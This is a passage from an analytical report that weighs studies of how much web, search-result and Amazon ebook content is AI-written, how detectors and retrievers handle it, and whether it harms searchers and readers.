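In the second example this gives (0.298 − 0.01) ÷ (0.73 − 0.01), or 40%. Error rates measured in tests may not hold on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a test collection. When they ran it on web pages collected before 2022, which contained almost no AI text, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. They suspect that site templates triggered the flags.

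Detectors are more reliable for estimating how many pages are AI-written than for judging a single page. Pew Research Center's methods note *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* compared Open Pangram with Pangram's commercial detector on 62,370 pages. The two agreed on 96% of the pages, but mostly because both classified most pages as human-written. The published figures imply that both detectors flagged only about half of the pages that at least one of them flagged as AI-written. Even so, they flagged similar numbers of pages overall.

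### Why the estimates differ

Visokay and colleagues scored 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. After correcting for the detectors' false positives and false negatives, they estimated that a language model had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. Their 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, understates the uncertainty because the data can't fully separate an increase in AI text from an increase in detector mistakes. The estimate rose to 27.7% when they assumed that the detectors' accuracy hadn't changed since 2022, and fell to between 9% and 22% in a small pilot that allowed for gradual changes in accuracy.

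The differences between parts of the web are more dependable. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by how many other well-linked domains link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most linked domains, a group of about 900 that includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. It appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least linked domains, which include the websites of dog walkers, hair salons and roofers. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses.

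In the essay accompanying Pew's methods note, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and detector but found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. The most comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues, also for English pages only, is 32.8%. One reason for the gap is that Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of the archive's captures. They also corrected for AI text that the detector missed, while Pew reported the raw share. The detector settings probably differed too, since Open Pangram flagged only about 1% of pre-ChatGPT pages in Pew's sample.

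Visokay and colleagues calculate that if they had counted every English page, the detector would have flagged 13% to 19%. Pew's 10% lies below this range, so part of the gap remains unexplained, although they say the range "brackets" Pew's figure.

The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable date, and Pew Research Center warns that these aren't a random sample. News stories and blog posts are probably over-represented.

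Pew cites Dolezal and colleagues' estimate, also 35%, as support for its own, but the two studies measured different things and could easily have reached the same number by chance. Dolezal and colleagues counted sites that the Internet Archive had newly captured by mid-2025 and judged each one by the longest paragraph on a single page. Pew's figure comes from a year later and covers everything dated since November 2022.

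Graphite found the highest share, 50%, by counting only new articles. Its 55,400 pages all had a publication date, at least 100 words, and a label in their code marking them as articles. Content farms mostly produce articles, so a high share is unsurprising.

| Study | What it counted | AI share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of text | 24% | August 2026 |
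| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | 10% | July 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | July 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English sites | 35% | Mid-2025 |
| Graphite | New English articles | 50% | Early 2026 |
| He and Govindan | New English sites with mostly AI-written prose | 21% | Early 2026 |

Most of these studies rely on Pangram's detectors, so they are not fully independent. A blind spot in Pangram's method would affect every study that uses it. Graphite averaged Pangram's results with those of two rival detectors and saw the same trend in all three, which is somewhat reassuring.

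Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages is growing faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6. Both can be right, because AI pages accumulate even when their share of new pages is constant. If a web of 1,000 human-written pages gains 200 pages a year, half of them AI-written, the AI share of the whole web rises to 8% after one year, 14% after two and 19% after three. But the yearly increase shrinks in this example, so faster growth needs another explanation, such as AI text spreading to pages that aren't articles, or site owners rewriting their old pages.

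### From the web to the results page

Pages on popular sites get far more visitors than most, and AI text is less common on well-linked domains. We can roughly adjust for this using PageRank, which estimates how much time someone who clicked links at random would spend on each domain. The most linked domains would get about 30% of that time but have only 4% of the pages. When we weight the shares that Visokay and colleagues report by this time, AI text makes up an estimated 16% to 21% of what such a person would read, compared with 24% before weighting. Real people mostly don't click at random, though, and many start from a search engine.

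Researchers He and Govindan measured AI-written text in search results directly. Their system, DeGenTWeb, classifies whole sites because detectors make too many mistakes on single pages. It removes menus and footers, then discards pages that have fewer than about 150 words, aren't continuous prose, or mostly repeat other pages on the same site. If at least 15 pages remain, the detector Binoculars scores 15 of them. A simple classifier then labels the site as AI-dominant or not, using nine numbers that summarise the spread of scores.

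Using 15 pages per site greatly reduces errors, because a few wrong scores no longer decide the result. The system missed about 15% of the AI-dominant test sites when it used one page per site. With 15, it missed at most 1.5% in nine trials out of ten, and wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of human sites archived in 2014. It missed 2% to 3% of sites from two commercial AI website builders. When a model had only polished text that people wrote, the system flagged no more than three of 328 sites.

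Between February and August 2025, the researchers searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions, each the title of a wikiHow article. At least one AI-dominant site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the questions, and in the top twenty for 63.5%. Of the sites they could classify, 13.6% were AI-dominant.

Only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites that appeared had the 15 suitable, collectable pages needed for classification. If none of the others were AI-dominant, the share of AI-dominant sites would be 4.2%. The share of results is more useful than the share of sites. AI-dominant sites appeared about six times each on average, filling roughly 15,000 of the 200,000 places in the results, or 7.5%. That share would be about 14% if the unclassified sites were like the classified ones. So someone looking at ten results would see about one AI-dominant site on average, although more than half of the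 searches had none that the system could identify.

Within Bing's top twenty results, these sites ranked only slightly lower than other sites, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. Bing may have kept many more of them out of the top twenty, which this comparison would not show.

A site's age is a poor guide to whether a person wrote its pages. About two thirds of the AI-dominant sites in Bing's results had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some of these had been unused or abandoned, and others had switched from human writing to AI. One, RAMIndustries.com, published car-maintenance guides that each began with a stray formatting code, almost certainly left over from a chatbot's output. Among sites with a steady record from 2020 to 2022, the AI-dominant ones typically gained 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before it, compared with 0.7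 times as many for other sites.

### Who runs the sites

Many AI-dominant sites belong to ordinary businesses rather than content farms. Of about 10,000 that He and Govindan examined across both Common Crawl and Bing, more than a third belonged to service businesses such as plumbers and clinics, which may only be using AI-written pages to attract local customers. Another 14% were online shops, about 29% were publishers or blogs, and 10% existed mainly for affiliate links or search traffic.

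Money seems to be a common motive for running AI-dominant sites. In the Common Crawl sample, 80% of these sites had a clear financial reason to attract visitors, compared with 60% of other sites. The two groups hardly differed in Bing's results, possibly because how-to questions attract commercial sites of both kinds.

The researchers traced owners through the account numbers that AdSense and affiliate schemes use to pay publishers. Among AI-dominant sites with an AdSense account, 17.3% shared it with another site in the sample, about twice the rate for other sites. The largest group was the 18-site network mentioned earlier. Each of its sites covers one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The sites have between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each.

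A survey of sites counts a network like this as only 18 sites, even though it contains hundreds of thousands of pages. The site figures therefore understate how much one operator can publish. They also leave out many links between sites, because an owner can open separate accounts or use none.

### The models it can't detect

DeGenTWeb worked well on text from models released in 2025 or earlier. In September 2026 the researchers tried it on 67 new sites from Wix, a website builder that had just overhauled its AI tool, and it flagged none of them. They then made seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. The system missed every site written by GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, and most of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It still caught most sites written by MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

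In He and Govindan's Common Crawl data, the AI-dominant share of new sites rose from 2% in late 2022 to 25% in the first half of 2025, and then dipped. They suspect it dipped because publishers had moved to models whose text their detector, Binoculars, can't recognise, and they treat all their figures as lower bounds.

Pangram's commercial detector is better but expensive. In a small test, it correctly classified all 1,320 pages, half of them from the new Wix sites. Using it to classify 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

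### Google and AI assistants

The best-known figures for Google come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Ahrefs sells software to people who want their pages to rank, and its many customers who write with AI will welcome the finding that Google doesn't penalize it. Graphite, a marketing agency that helps clients such as Adobe and Upwork grow, has a reason to tell clients that cheap AI articles don't work. These interests don't make either finding wrong, but independent researchers should try to replicate both.

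In the Ahrefs study described earlier, pages with less AI text appeared in Google's results two to three times as often as pages with more. If that ratio applied to the 24% of pages that Visokay and colleagues identify, those pages would make up about 10% to 14% of the pages shown. This estimate is rough because the two studies define AI text differently.

Graphite says that AI-generated articles "largely do not appear" in Google or ChatGPT, citing another of its own studies. It also suspects that they get less traffic than human-written articles, but hasn't measured this. It suggests that AI-generated articles stopped growing as a share of new articles because they do poorly in search.

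AI assistants that search the web choose sources on the user's behalf, and some of those sources appear to be AI-generated. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram's detector classed about 16% of the distinct sources the assistants cited as AI-generated, and the share was highest for questions about the environment. Graphite's "largely" could still be true with a share of 16%.

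Allaham and Diakopoulos also mention research that found reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block the programs that collect text for AI companies. An assistant may therefore have fewer good pages to choose from than an ordinary search engine. Their 16% counts each source once, however often the assistants cited it, so it doesn't measure how much of the answers came from AI-written pages.

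### Why Bing and Google may differ

Bing ranked AI-dominant sites about as high as other sites, while Google seems to show AI-heavy pages much less often. Google may filter better, but the difference could also come from what each study compared. Ahrefs compared pages that appeared in Google's results with pages that didn't, whereas He and Govindan compared the positions of sites already in Bing's results. Both search engines could leave out most AI pages and rank the remaining ones normally.

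The questions also differed. Simple how-to questions are easy for a language model to answer and attract publishers who want traffic, so AI-dominant sites may do better on them than on searches for a particular company or recent news. The Bing searches date from 2025, and since then publishers have had better models and search engines have had time to respond.

### What would settle it

Google and Microsoft could use their own records to measure how much AI-written text reaches people who search. They would need a random sample of real searches, with common searches counted as often as people make them, and a copy of each page as it appeared when someone saw it. They could then check the pages with an AI-text detector whose error rates they had measured on text from current models, and weight each page by the clicks it received.

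People's exposure to AI-written text could depend heavily on which results they click. Suppose one result in ten is AI-written. Exposure is 30% if that result always ranks first and gets 30% of the clicks, but 2% if it always ranks tenth and gets 2%. On Bing, AI-written and other results have the same average position, which suggests that exposure there lies between these extremes, but positions may still differ widely between subjects.

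Outside researchers could partly measure how much AI-written text reaches people who search by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that records their results and clicks. They would need many volunteers to study rare searches, where fewer good pages compete with weak ones. They would also need to record AI summaries and their sources, since some people read only the summary.

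## Whether AI-written pages are worse than the pages they displace

Whether an AI-written page harms searchers depends on *d*, how much worse it is for them than the page it displaces. The displaced page may have been a careful tutorial or a thin article by a low-paid writer, so comparing AI pages with the best human writing would overstate the harm. Few researchers have measured *d* directly, and most have instead studied something close to it, such as whether the web became less accurate as AI text spread.

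### Six beliefs about AI text

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about how AI text affects the internet. They surveyed 853 American adults, about 300 for each belief, and most respondents agreed with each one. They then sampled new websites for each month from August 2022 to May 2025 and estimated how much of the text was AI-generated or AI-assisted. For each belief, they checked whether a related measure, such as the share of pages with a positive tone, rose or fell with the amount of AI text.

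In the table, a correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight-line relationship, −1 means one falls as the other rises in such a relationship, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. The *p*-value is the chance of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relationship. Dolezal and colleagues counted correlations with *p*-values below 0.05 as significant.

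| Belief | What they measured | Correlation with AI text | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas are becoming less varied | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Errors are becoming more common | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing is becoming more cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Pages link less to other sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
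| Pages are getting longer but emptier | How far a computer can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Writing styles are converging | Similarity in style between pages | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the results for similar ideas and cheerful tone are significant. Running six tests raises the odds of getting a significant result by chance, but both results would pass a threshold six times as strict.

AI sites are 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites are, but random pages have little in common in either group. The average similarity score is 0.070 for AI sites and 0.053 for the rest, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Subject matter could also explain some of the gap, since many AI-dominant sites belong to businesses such as plumbers and clinics, and pages about plumbing resemble each other. The difference in tone is larger, with an average positivity score of 0.70 for AI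 sites and 0.34 for the rest. A cheerful tone matters more in a product review, where readers want to hear about the faults, than in instructions for unblocking a drain.

Public opinion and the evidence are furthest apart on style. About 83% of respondents thought distinct writing styles were disappearing, but the correlation was not significant. The paper describes its measure of style in two ways, and the more detailed description is overlap in three-character sequences. That measure could easily miss the uniform voice readers complain about, because two articles can share a tone while using different words.

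### What the monthly comparison can miss

Two things that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. The share of AI text climbed from almost nothing to about 35% over the study period, so anything else that grew steadily would correlate with it. Comparing AI sites with other sites avoids this problem, but the two groups may still differ in topic.

The accuracy check could also have missed a real effect, so its result is easy to overinterpret. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, picked out up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 online workers each checked the claims from five pages. They therefore covered at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight pages and about 38 claims for each month. The workers took 41 minutes on average, or less than two minutes per claim if each checked 25.

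If 10% of claims on human-written pages and 15% on AI pages were false, the overall error rate would rise only from 10% to 11.75% as AI text grew to 35% of pages. With 38 claims a month, chance alone would typically move the monthly rate up or down by about five percentage points. The expected correlation between AI share and error rate would then be about 0.1, but with 33 monthly samples, a correlation must be about 0.34 or higher to be significant. The test would therefore very probably have missed an error rate 50% higher on AI pages than on human ones. Its result makes a very large increase in falsehoods unlikely but is little evidence for or against a moderate one.

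The sample also consists of new websites in general, not the pages that searchers saw. And an accurate page can still be worse, for example because it takes eight paragraphs to reach the answer.

### Adding synthetic pages to real search results

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, came closer to comparing AI-written pages with the pages they displace by adding AI pages to real search results. All three work for Naver, a South Korean search company. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search queries with human-checked answers, and used Google to collect ten pages for each question. A language model judged that 51.7% of these pages gave the right answer.

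Next, they used GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, to imitate a content farm. For each question, it wrote twenty articles, each combining a random selection of the ten original pages. They prompted it to act as an SEO specialist and include distinctive keywords from the originals. The same judge rated 66.8% of these synthetic pages correct.

The researchers added the synthetic pages one at a time, until every question had ten original pages and twenty AI pages. They ranked each pool in two ways, with BM25 and with GPT-5-nano. BM25 is a standard formula that scores a page by how often it contains the words of the query, with extra weight for rare words. GPT-5-nano then wrote an answer from the top ten pages, and the judge compared it with the reference answer.

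| AI pages per question | AI share of the pool | AI share of the top ten (BM25 / GPT-5-nano) | Correct answers (BM25 / GPT-5-nano) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% / 0% | 68.2% / 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% / 45% | 69.5% / 70.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% / 76% | 69.1% / 70.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% / 80% | 67.7% / 70.2% |

AI pages made up about 80% of the top ten results. A random draw from the pool would have given them 67%, so both rankers placed them higher than the originals, but by less than it seems from the 80% alone. The accuracy of the answers barely changed, and with 1,000 questions, changes of one or two points could be due to chance.

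On this evidence, the synthetic pages deserved their rankings. If the pages in the top ten were typical of their kind, someone who opened one at random would have found the right answer about 64% of the time at the end of the experiment, up from 52% at the start. That would make *d* negative, meaning that searchers gained, probably because an article compiled from several pages has several chances to include the right answer.

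This favorable result applies only to AI pages written with material from existing sites. GPT-5-nano could copy from Google's top ten results, much as Causal could work from Exceljet's list of pages, but a model that writes from a title alone has no such help. The judge was also a language model from the same family as the writer, which may have made it lenient. It checked only whether the answer was on the page, not how long a person would take to find it.

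### Deliberately misleading pages

In a separate test, Yu and colleagues made pages meant to mislead. The model wrote a clickbait article without seeing the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. The judge still marked 38.4% of these pages as correct, presumably because the changes often didn't alter the answer to the question.

These pages made up 14% of BM25's top ten results when they were a third of the pool, 24% when they were half and 19% when they were two thirds. Their share of GPT-5-nano's top ten stayed below 0.1% throughout. The answers cited almost none of them, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 67.9% with GPT-5-nano. People might do worse than the answering model, because someone who opens one misleading page doesn't usually have the other nine open to compare.

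The contrast between the two tests also helps to explain the 80%. The same cheap model wrote both sets of pages, but one set dominated the search results while most of the other didn't appear in them, so AI authorship alone can't account for the difference. The SEO pages probably ranked well because they contained the originals' keywords and much of their substance.

### Why stable accuracy can hide a loss

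Yu and colleagues call the results of the SEO test "deceptively healthy" because accuracy held steady while the number of independent sources fell. That fall could matter because pages that share a source can also share its errors. Suppose each of three pages has a 70% chance of being right. If their writers worked independently, all three are wrong 2.7% of the time. If all three are rewrites of a single page, they are all wrong 30% of the time, although the average accuracy is the same.

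The difference affects anyone who checks one page against another. A reader who finds three independent pages in agreement can be at least 92% sure of the answer, but if the pages are copies, the reader should still be only 70% sure. Readers usually can't tell whether pages are independent. Someone who doubted Causal's invented Excel feature could have checked a second tutorial and found no mention of it, unless that tutorial was a rewrite of the first.

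Real search results fall somewhere between these extremes. Each of the synthetic pages drew on several originals, and content-farm writers were copying one another long before AI. But average accuracy can't measure this kind of loss, and it doesn't apply to searches with no single right answer, such as how to comfort a grieving friend, where ten versions of the same advice are less useful than three people's different experiences.

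### Whether ranking models favour AI text

An AI page could also displace a human one for reasons unrelated to quality. Many search systems use a neural retriever, a model that turns queries and pages into lists of numbers and ranks pages by how closely their numbers match the query's. In 2024 Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported that such models tend to rank AI text above human text with the same meaning, an effect they called source bias.

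*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduced the finding and then narrowed it. Dai's team had taken passages from two test collections, had the model Llama 2 rewrite them, and mixed the rewrites with the originals. With one retriever, the correct human passage came first for 15% of queries about scientific claims, and its AI rewrite came first for 25%. The gap was much smaller with another retriever on a collection of general questions, where the human passage came first for 26% of queries and the rewrite for 28%.

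All four retrievers in that comparison had the same final stage of training, on MS MARCO. When Xion and Nejdl tested models that had not had this training, the bias was inconsistent. Before training on MS MARCO, a retriever called Contriever ranked the human passage first more often on the scientific queries, by 28% to 23%. Afterwards, it ranked the rewrite first more often, by 31% to 24%.

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers whose training relied most on examples that people had marked as relevant ranked AI text above human text in all 70 combinations, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The other eight gave mixed results. The preference didn't reverse when the researchers lengthened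 the AI passages to check whether being shorter had helped them.

They attribute the bias to people marking well-written passages as relevant. In MS MARCO, the marked passages are more predictable and use slightly rarer words than the rest, and AI text differs from human text in the same ways. A retriever can therefore learn to score passages on the style of a good answer as well as its content. But the measured links are weak, with correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between unpredictable wording and ranking score. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers' own internal representations and found that it matched relevance little better than chance. Both teams attribute the bias to training, but it is unclear exactly what the models learn. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias either by choosing more balanced training examples or by removing the part of each page's numerical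 representation that correlates with AI style.

Older ranking methods behave differently. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that earlier tests of word-matching methods found varying preferences between human and AI text. Commercial search engines also use links, reputation and other signals, which could outweigh a small bias in one component. In the Bing results that He and Govindan collected, AI-dominant sites ranked very slightly lower than others, so other factors offset any advantage they had.

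The experiments on source bias compare passages with the same meaning. A searcher who gets the AI rewrite instead of the original therefore loses little from that one choice, although the person who wrote the original misses out on the visit.

### Search quality before and after ChatGPT

Complaints about poor search results are older than AI text. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) repeated 7,392 searches for product recommendations, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", over about a year ending in September 2023. It collected the top twenty results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results.

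Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of the results on Startpage and 42% on Bing. They made up 18% of the results when a simple word-matching engine ran the same searches on an archive of popular pages, and just over 2% of the archive as a whole. Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive wording.

Google's ranking updates removed many spam sites, but others returned between updates. By the end of the year, its results contained somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, and Bing, which started with more, had improved even more. The vocabulary of the pages nevertheless became less varied on all three search engines. Bevendorff and colleagues didn't test whether the pages recommended good products, and a repetitive review can still do so. Their results do suggest that AI-written product reviews often competed with poor pages, and that searchers lost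 little when those pages were displaced.

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), a later audit, reports that only 36% of the pages Google returned for a typical query in October 2023 were still in the results in March 2024. Google completed three broad ranking updates and two spam updates over the full study, but these don't seem to have changed the average quality of the websites in the results much.

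Ratings of whole websites can miss a decline within a site, though. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with dated pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, and the text on 14% of them had shifted clearly towards the machine-written end of their scale. One of these sites, employeebenefitscenter.net, kept the same author name and subjects, but its posts became more formulaic and their typical length fell from 474 words to 373. In cases like this, AI text replaces human text on the same site, and a search engine that relies on the site's reputation may not detect the change.

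### Searchers' time and satisfaction

The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), a survey of US consumers, scores companies out of 100. Google's highest score was 86, in 2008 and 2009, and its lowest was 75, in 2022, according to Search Engine Land's *Survey*. ACSI's *Search Engines and Information* gives scores of 80 for 2023 and 81 for 2024. So satisfaction with Google recovered in the two years when AI text was first spreading across the web.

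That counts against the idea that AI pages quickly made search unbearable, but it shows little else. People rate the whole service and can't know about the better page they never saw. The 2024 score also predates much of the growth in AI text.

Few studies seem to have timed people using AI-written pages or counted the mistakes they made afterwards. Researchers have done more work on AI answers and summaries. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and Frommholz, 2026), 30 people used an academic search engine with and without AI summaries of the results. They rated the version with summaries slightly better for workload and satisfaction, but the differences weren't significant. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes a much larger experiment with AI answers, which recorded the seconds and clicks people spent on each search task. Participants took longer when the answer linked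 to its sources, perhaps because they had something to check. The extra time is therefore not always wasted, so a good study would also need to record whether people got the right answer.

### An experiment that would settle it

A search company could measure *d* with a randomised trial. For searches whose top ten results include a page from an AI-dominant site, it would show half the users the normal results and the other half the same results with that page removed and the lower ones moved up. Because users are assigned at random, the company could attribute any difference in time spent or repeated searches to the AI page if the trial were large enough. It would also have to ask some users what they had concluded and have experts mark the answers without knowing which results each person saw. Otherwise, a user who left quickly with a wrong answer would appear satisfied.

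The trial would have to be large. In the main break-even example, a page that earns $10 per thousand visits does more harm than good once it wastes 1.8 seconds per visit. If the time people spend on a search typically varies by a minute, the company would need about 17,000 searches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. If only one searcher in ten opens the AI page, the average difference shrinks to 0.18 seconds per search, and each group would need about 1.7 million searches. A trial of that size is far beyond a university laboratory but manageable for Google or Microsoft.

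The company should also run a version of the trial that removes every AI-dominant site from the results at once, to show what searchers lose because these sites exist. If a dozen content farms cover the same query and the trial removes only one page, a similar page would replace it and the trial would show no harm.

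## Machine-written books on Amazon

Amazon shows each book's price, sales rank and number of customer ratings, whereas outside researchers can rarely see how many people read a web page or what they thought of it. Books therefore offer the best evidence on whether a surge of cheap titles helps readers by giving them more choice or hinders them. Most machine-written books reach readers through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service, where listing a book costs almost nothing and doesn't require an editor's approval.

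### Three times as many books

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel, counted new English-language ebooks on Amazon by searching its 30 categories for every month from 2020 to 2025, and found about ten million. Monthly releases stayed near 100,000 until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, releases of travel books grew ninefold and self-help books fivefold, while releases of books on education and teaching didn't grow.

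The economists drew about 160 books at random from each category and month, ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of them through Pangram's detector, and counted a book as AI if the detector found any AI text in the preview. Almost no books from before 2023 met this test, but 23% did in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. A rough check supports these figures. If every release above the 2022 level were an AI book, a tripling of releases would make two thirds of new books AI, and in late 2025 the detector flagged just over 60% of new books. Neither US copyright registrations nor ISBNs, the numbers publishers use to identify books, showed a similar surge up to 2024.

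AI books attract fewer readers. Reimers and Waldfogel measure use by the number of customer ratings, adjusted to predict the total six years after release. AI books got about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, and scored about 0.2 stars lower.

Much of this gap reflects who uses AI. More than 40% of the books by authors who started after 2022 contain AI text, compared with about 10% for established authors. When the same author published books both with and without AI, the AI books got about 35% fewer ratings in 2023 and 29% fewer in 2025. So AI seems to make an author's books less appealing, but by much less than the raw comparison suggests, and the difference may be shrinking as models improve.

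Established authors released books at a steady rate until mid-2023 and then sped up. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, the retitled latest version of the paper, adds that these authors' output of books without AI has held steady.

### What the extra books are worth to readers

Readers can have more good books to choose from even if the average new book gets worse. If 5% of 1,000 new books are good, readers have 50 good ones. If releases triple and only 3% are good, they have 90. Reimers and Waldfogel found something like this below the very top of the market. Books ranked below the 200 most-used releases in a category each month were more widely used than before, but the top 200 were not.

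To value the change, they estimate consumer surplus, the most buyers would have paid for something minus what it cost them. Someone who would have paid up to $10 for a $4 book gains $6.

Their estimate relies on a model of how people choose. In the simplest version, a logit, each book *j* has an average appeal, δ*ⱼ*, which economists infer from how many people read it. Each reader also has a personal taste for each book, which the model treats as random, and picks whichever book they like best, or none. The surplus from the whole selection is then proportional to:

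ln(1 + the sum of e^δ*ⱼ* over all books)

Suppose 100 books each contribute 0.01 to the sum, for a total of 1 and a surplus of ln 2, or 0.693. Adding 100 less appealing books that each contribute 0.0001 raises the sum to 1.01 and the surplus to 0.698, a gain of 0.7%. Every extra book raises the surplus at least slightly, however bad it is, because e^δ*ⱼ* is always positive.

Reimers and Waldfogel use a nested logit model, which allows for the possibility that new books mainly take readers from other books rather than attract people who wouldn't have bought one. In the May 2026 revision, they compare each year's releases with and without the AI books. They estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how strongly they assume books compete with one another.

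Earlier estimates varied much more. In the paper's first version, from January, Reimers and Waldfogel wrote that AI could eventually raise surplus by a quarter to a half. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issues the paper, puts the gain at about 5% for the actual increase in releases and 10% for a tripling (NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026)). Those two estimates compared all books from before and after ChatGPT, so they aren't directly comparable with the 7.2%. In the latest abstract, Reimers and Waldfogel give no percentage and write that AI books raised surplus "only modestly". The 7.2% is therefore best treated as a rough estimate of the gain.

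### The cost the model leaves out

The model assumes that readers know every book on sale and can compare them without effort. It therefore leaves out the time readers spend sorting through bad books, and an extra title in the model can never make them worse off. In *The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast about the January version, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin point to this assumption that people can effortlessly ignore what they don't want, which economists call "free disposal".

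Reimers and Waldfogel don't include search costs in the May calculation either. They say only that star ratings may help readers find books in the larger selection, which is true of books that already have ratings. They do address poor information in a study of video games with Christoph Riedl, which Waldfogel summarises under *Recent publications*. They estimate there that perfectly informed buyers could gain more than the total they now spend.

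A little extra searching would cancel a reader's gain from AI books. Suppose a year's human-written releases are worth $50 to a reader beyond what they cost. A gain of 7.2% is then $3.60, or about eleven minutes of the reader's time at $20 an hour. If AI books add more than that to the reader's browsing over the year, the reader loses overall. The $50 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the extra browsing.

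Some bad purchases also count as benefits in the model. Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever makes people buy a book, and they measure it by the number of ratings, so a one-star rating counts as much as a five-star one. When people buy a worthless guide because of its convincing cover, their purchases can therefore add to their estimated surplus.

### What happens to other authors

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, examined Amazon from the authors' side. They ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels through the AI detector Pangram. The novels were in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, and were released between January 2023 and March 2026. They matched the results to daily sales data from one of the five largest publishers. The publisher has an interest in the outcome because courts are considering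 whether AI companies harm the market for the books they train on.

The table shows how books with different amounts of AI text sold in their launch period, which covers advance orders and roughly the first 90 days on sale.

| Detected AI text | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Share of the best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
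| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues found a lower AI share of titles than Reimers and Waldfogel did, partly because they left out books with hardly any sales. They also looked only at fiction, whereas AI text is most common in travel and computing books.

Novels with more than 25% AI text sold poorly on average, but their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. By then, they also made up 31% of the newest arrivals in the top 25 of each genre, a ranking of only the novels in the sample, not Amazon's bestseller list. The most successful of them earned $643,000 before Amazon took its share.

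Such books may also be less original. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These phrases made up 45% of the text of the 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, 38% of the 50 top-earning novels with no AI text, and 19% of 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. The overlap doesn't prove that text in a novel came from any particular book.

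In the most quoted result, the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over three years while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) presents this as evidence that human authors are losing money. But the sample contains no books released before 2023, so the baseline is a single quarter's new books, and the comparison would look bad even in a healthy market.

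Suppose 100 books come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the first quarter, 100 books earn $100,000. In the thirteenth, 1,300 books earn $220,000. The number of selling books has grown 13-fold and revenue only 2.2-fold, although each new book earns as much as before.

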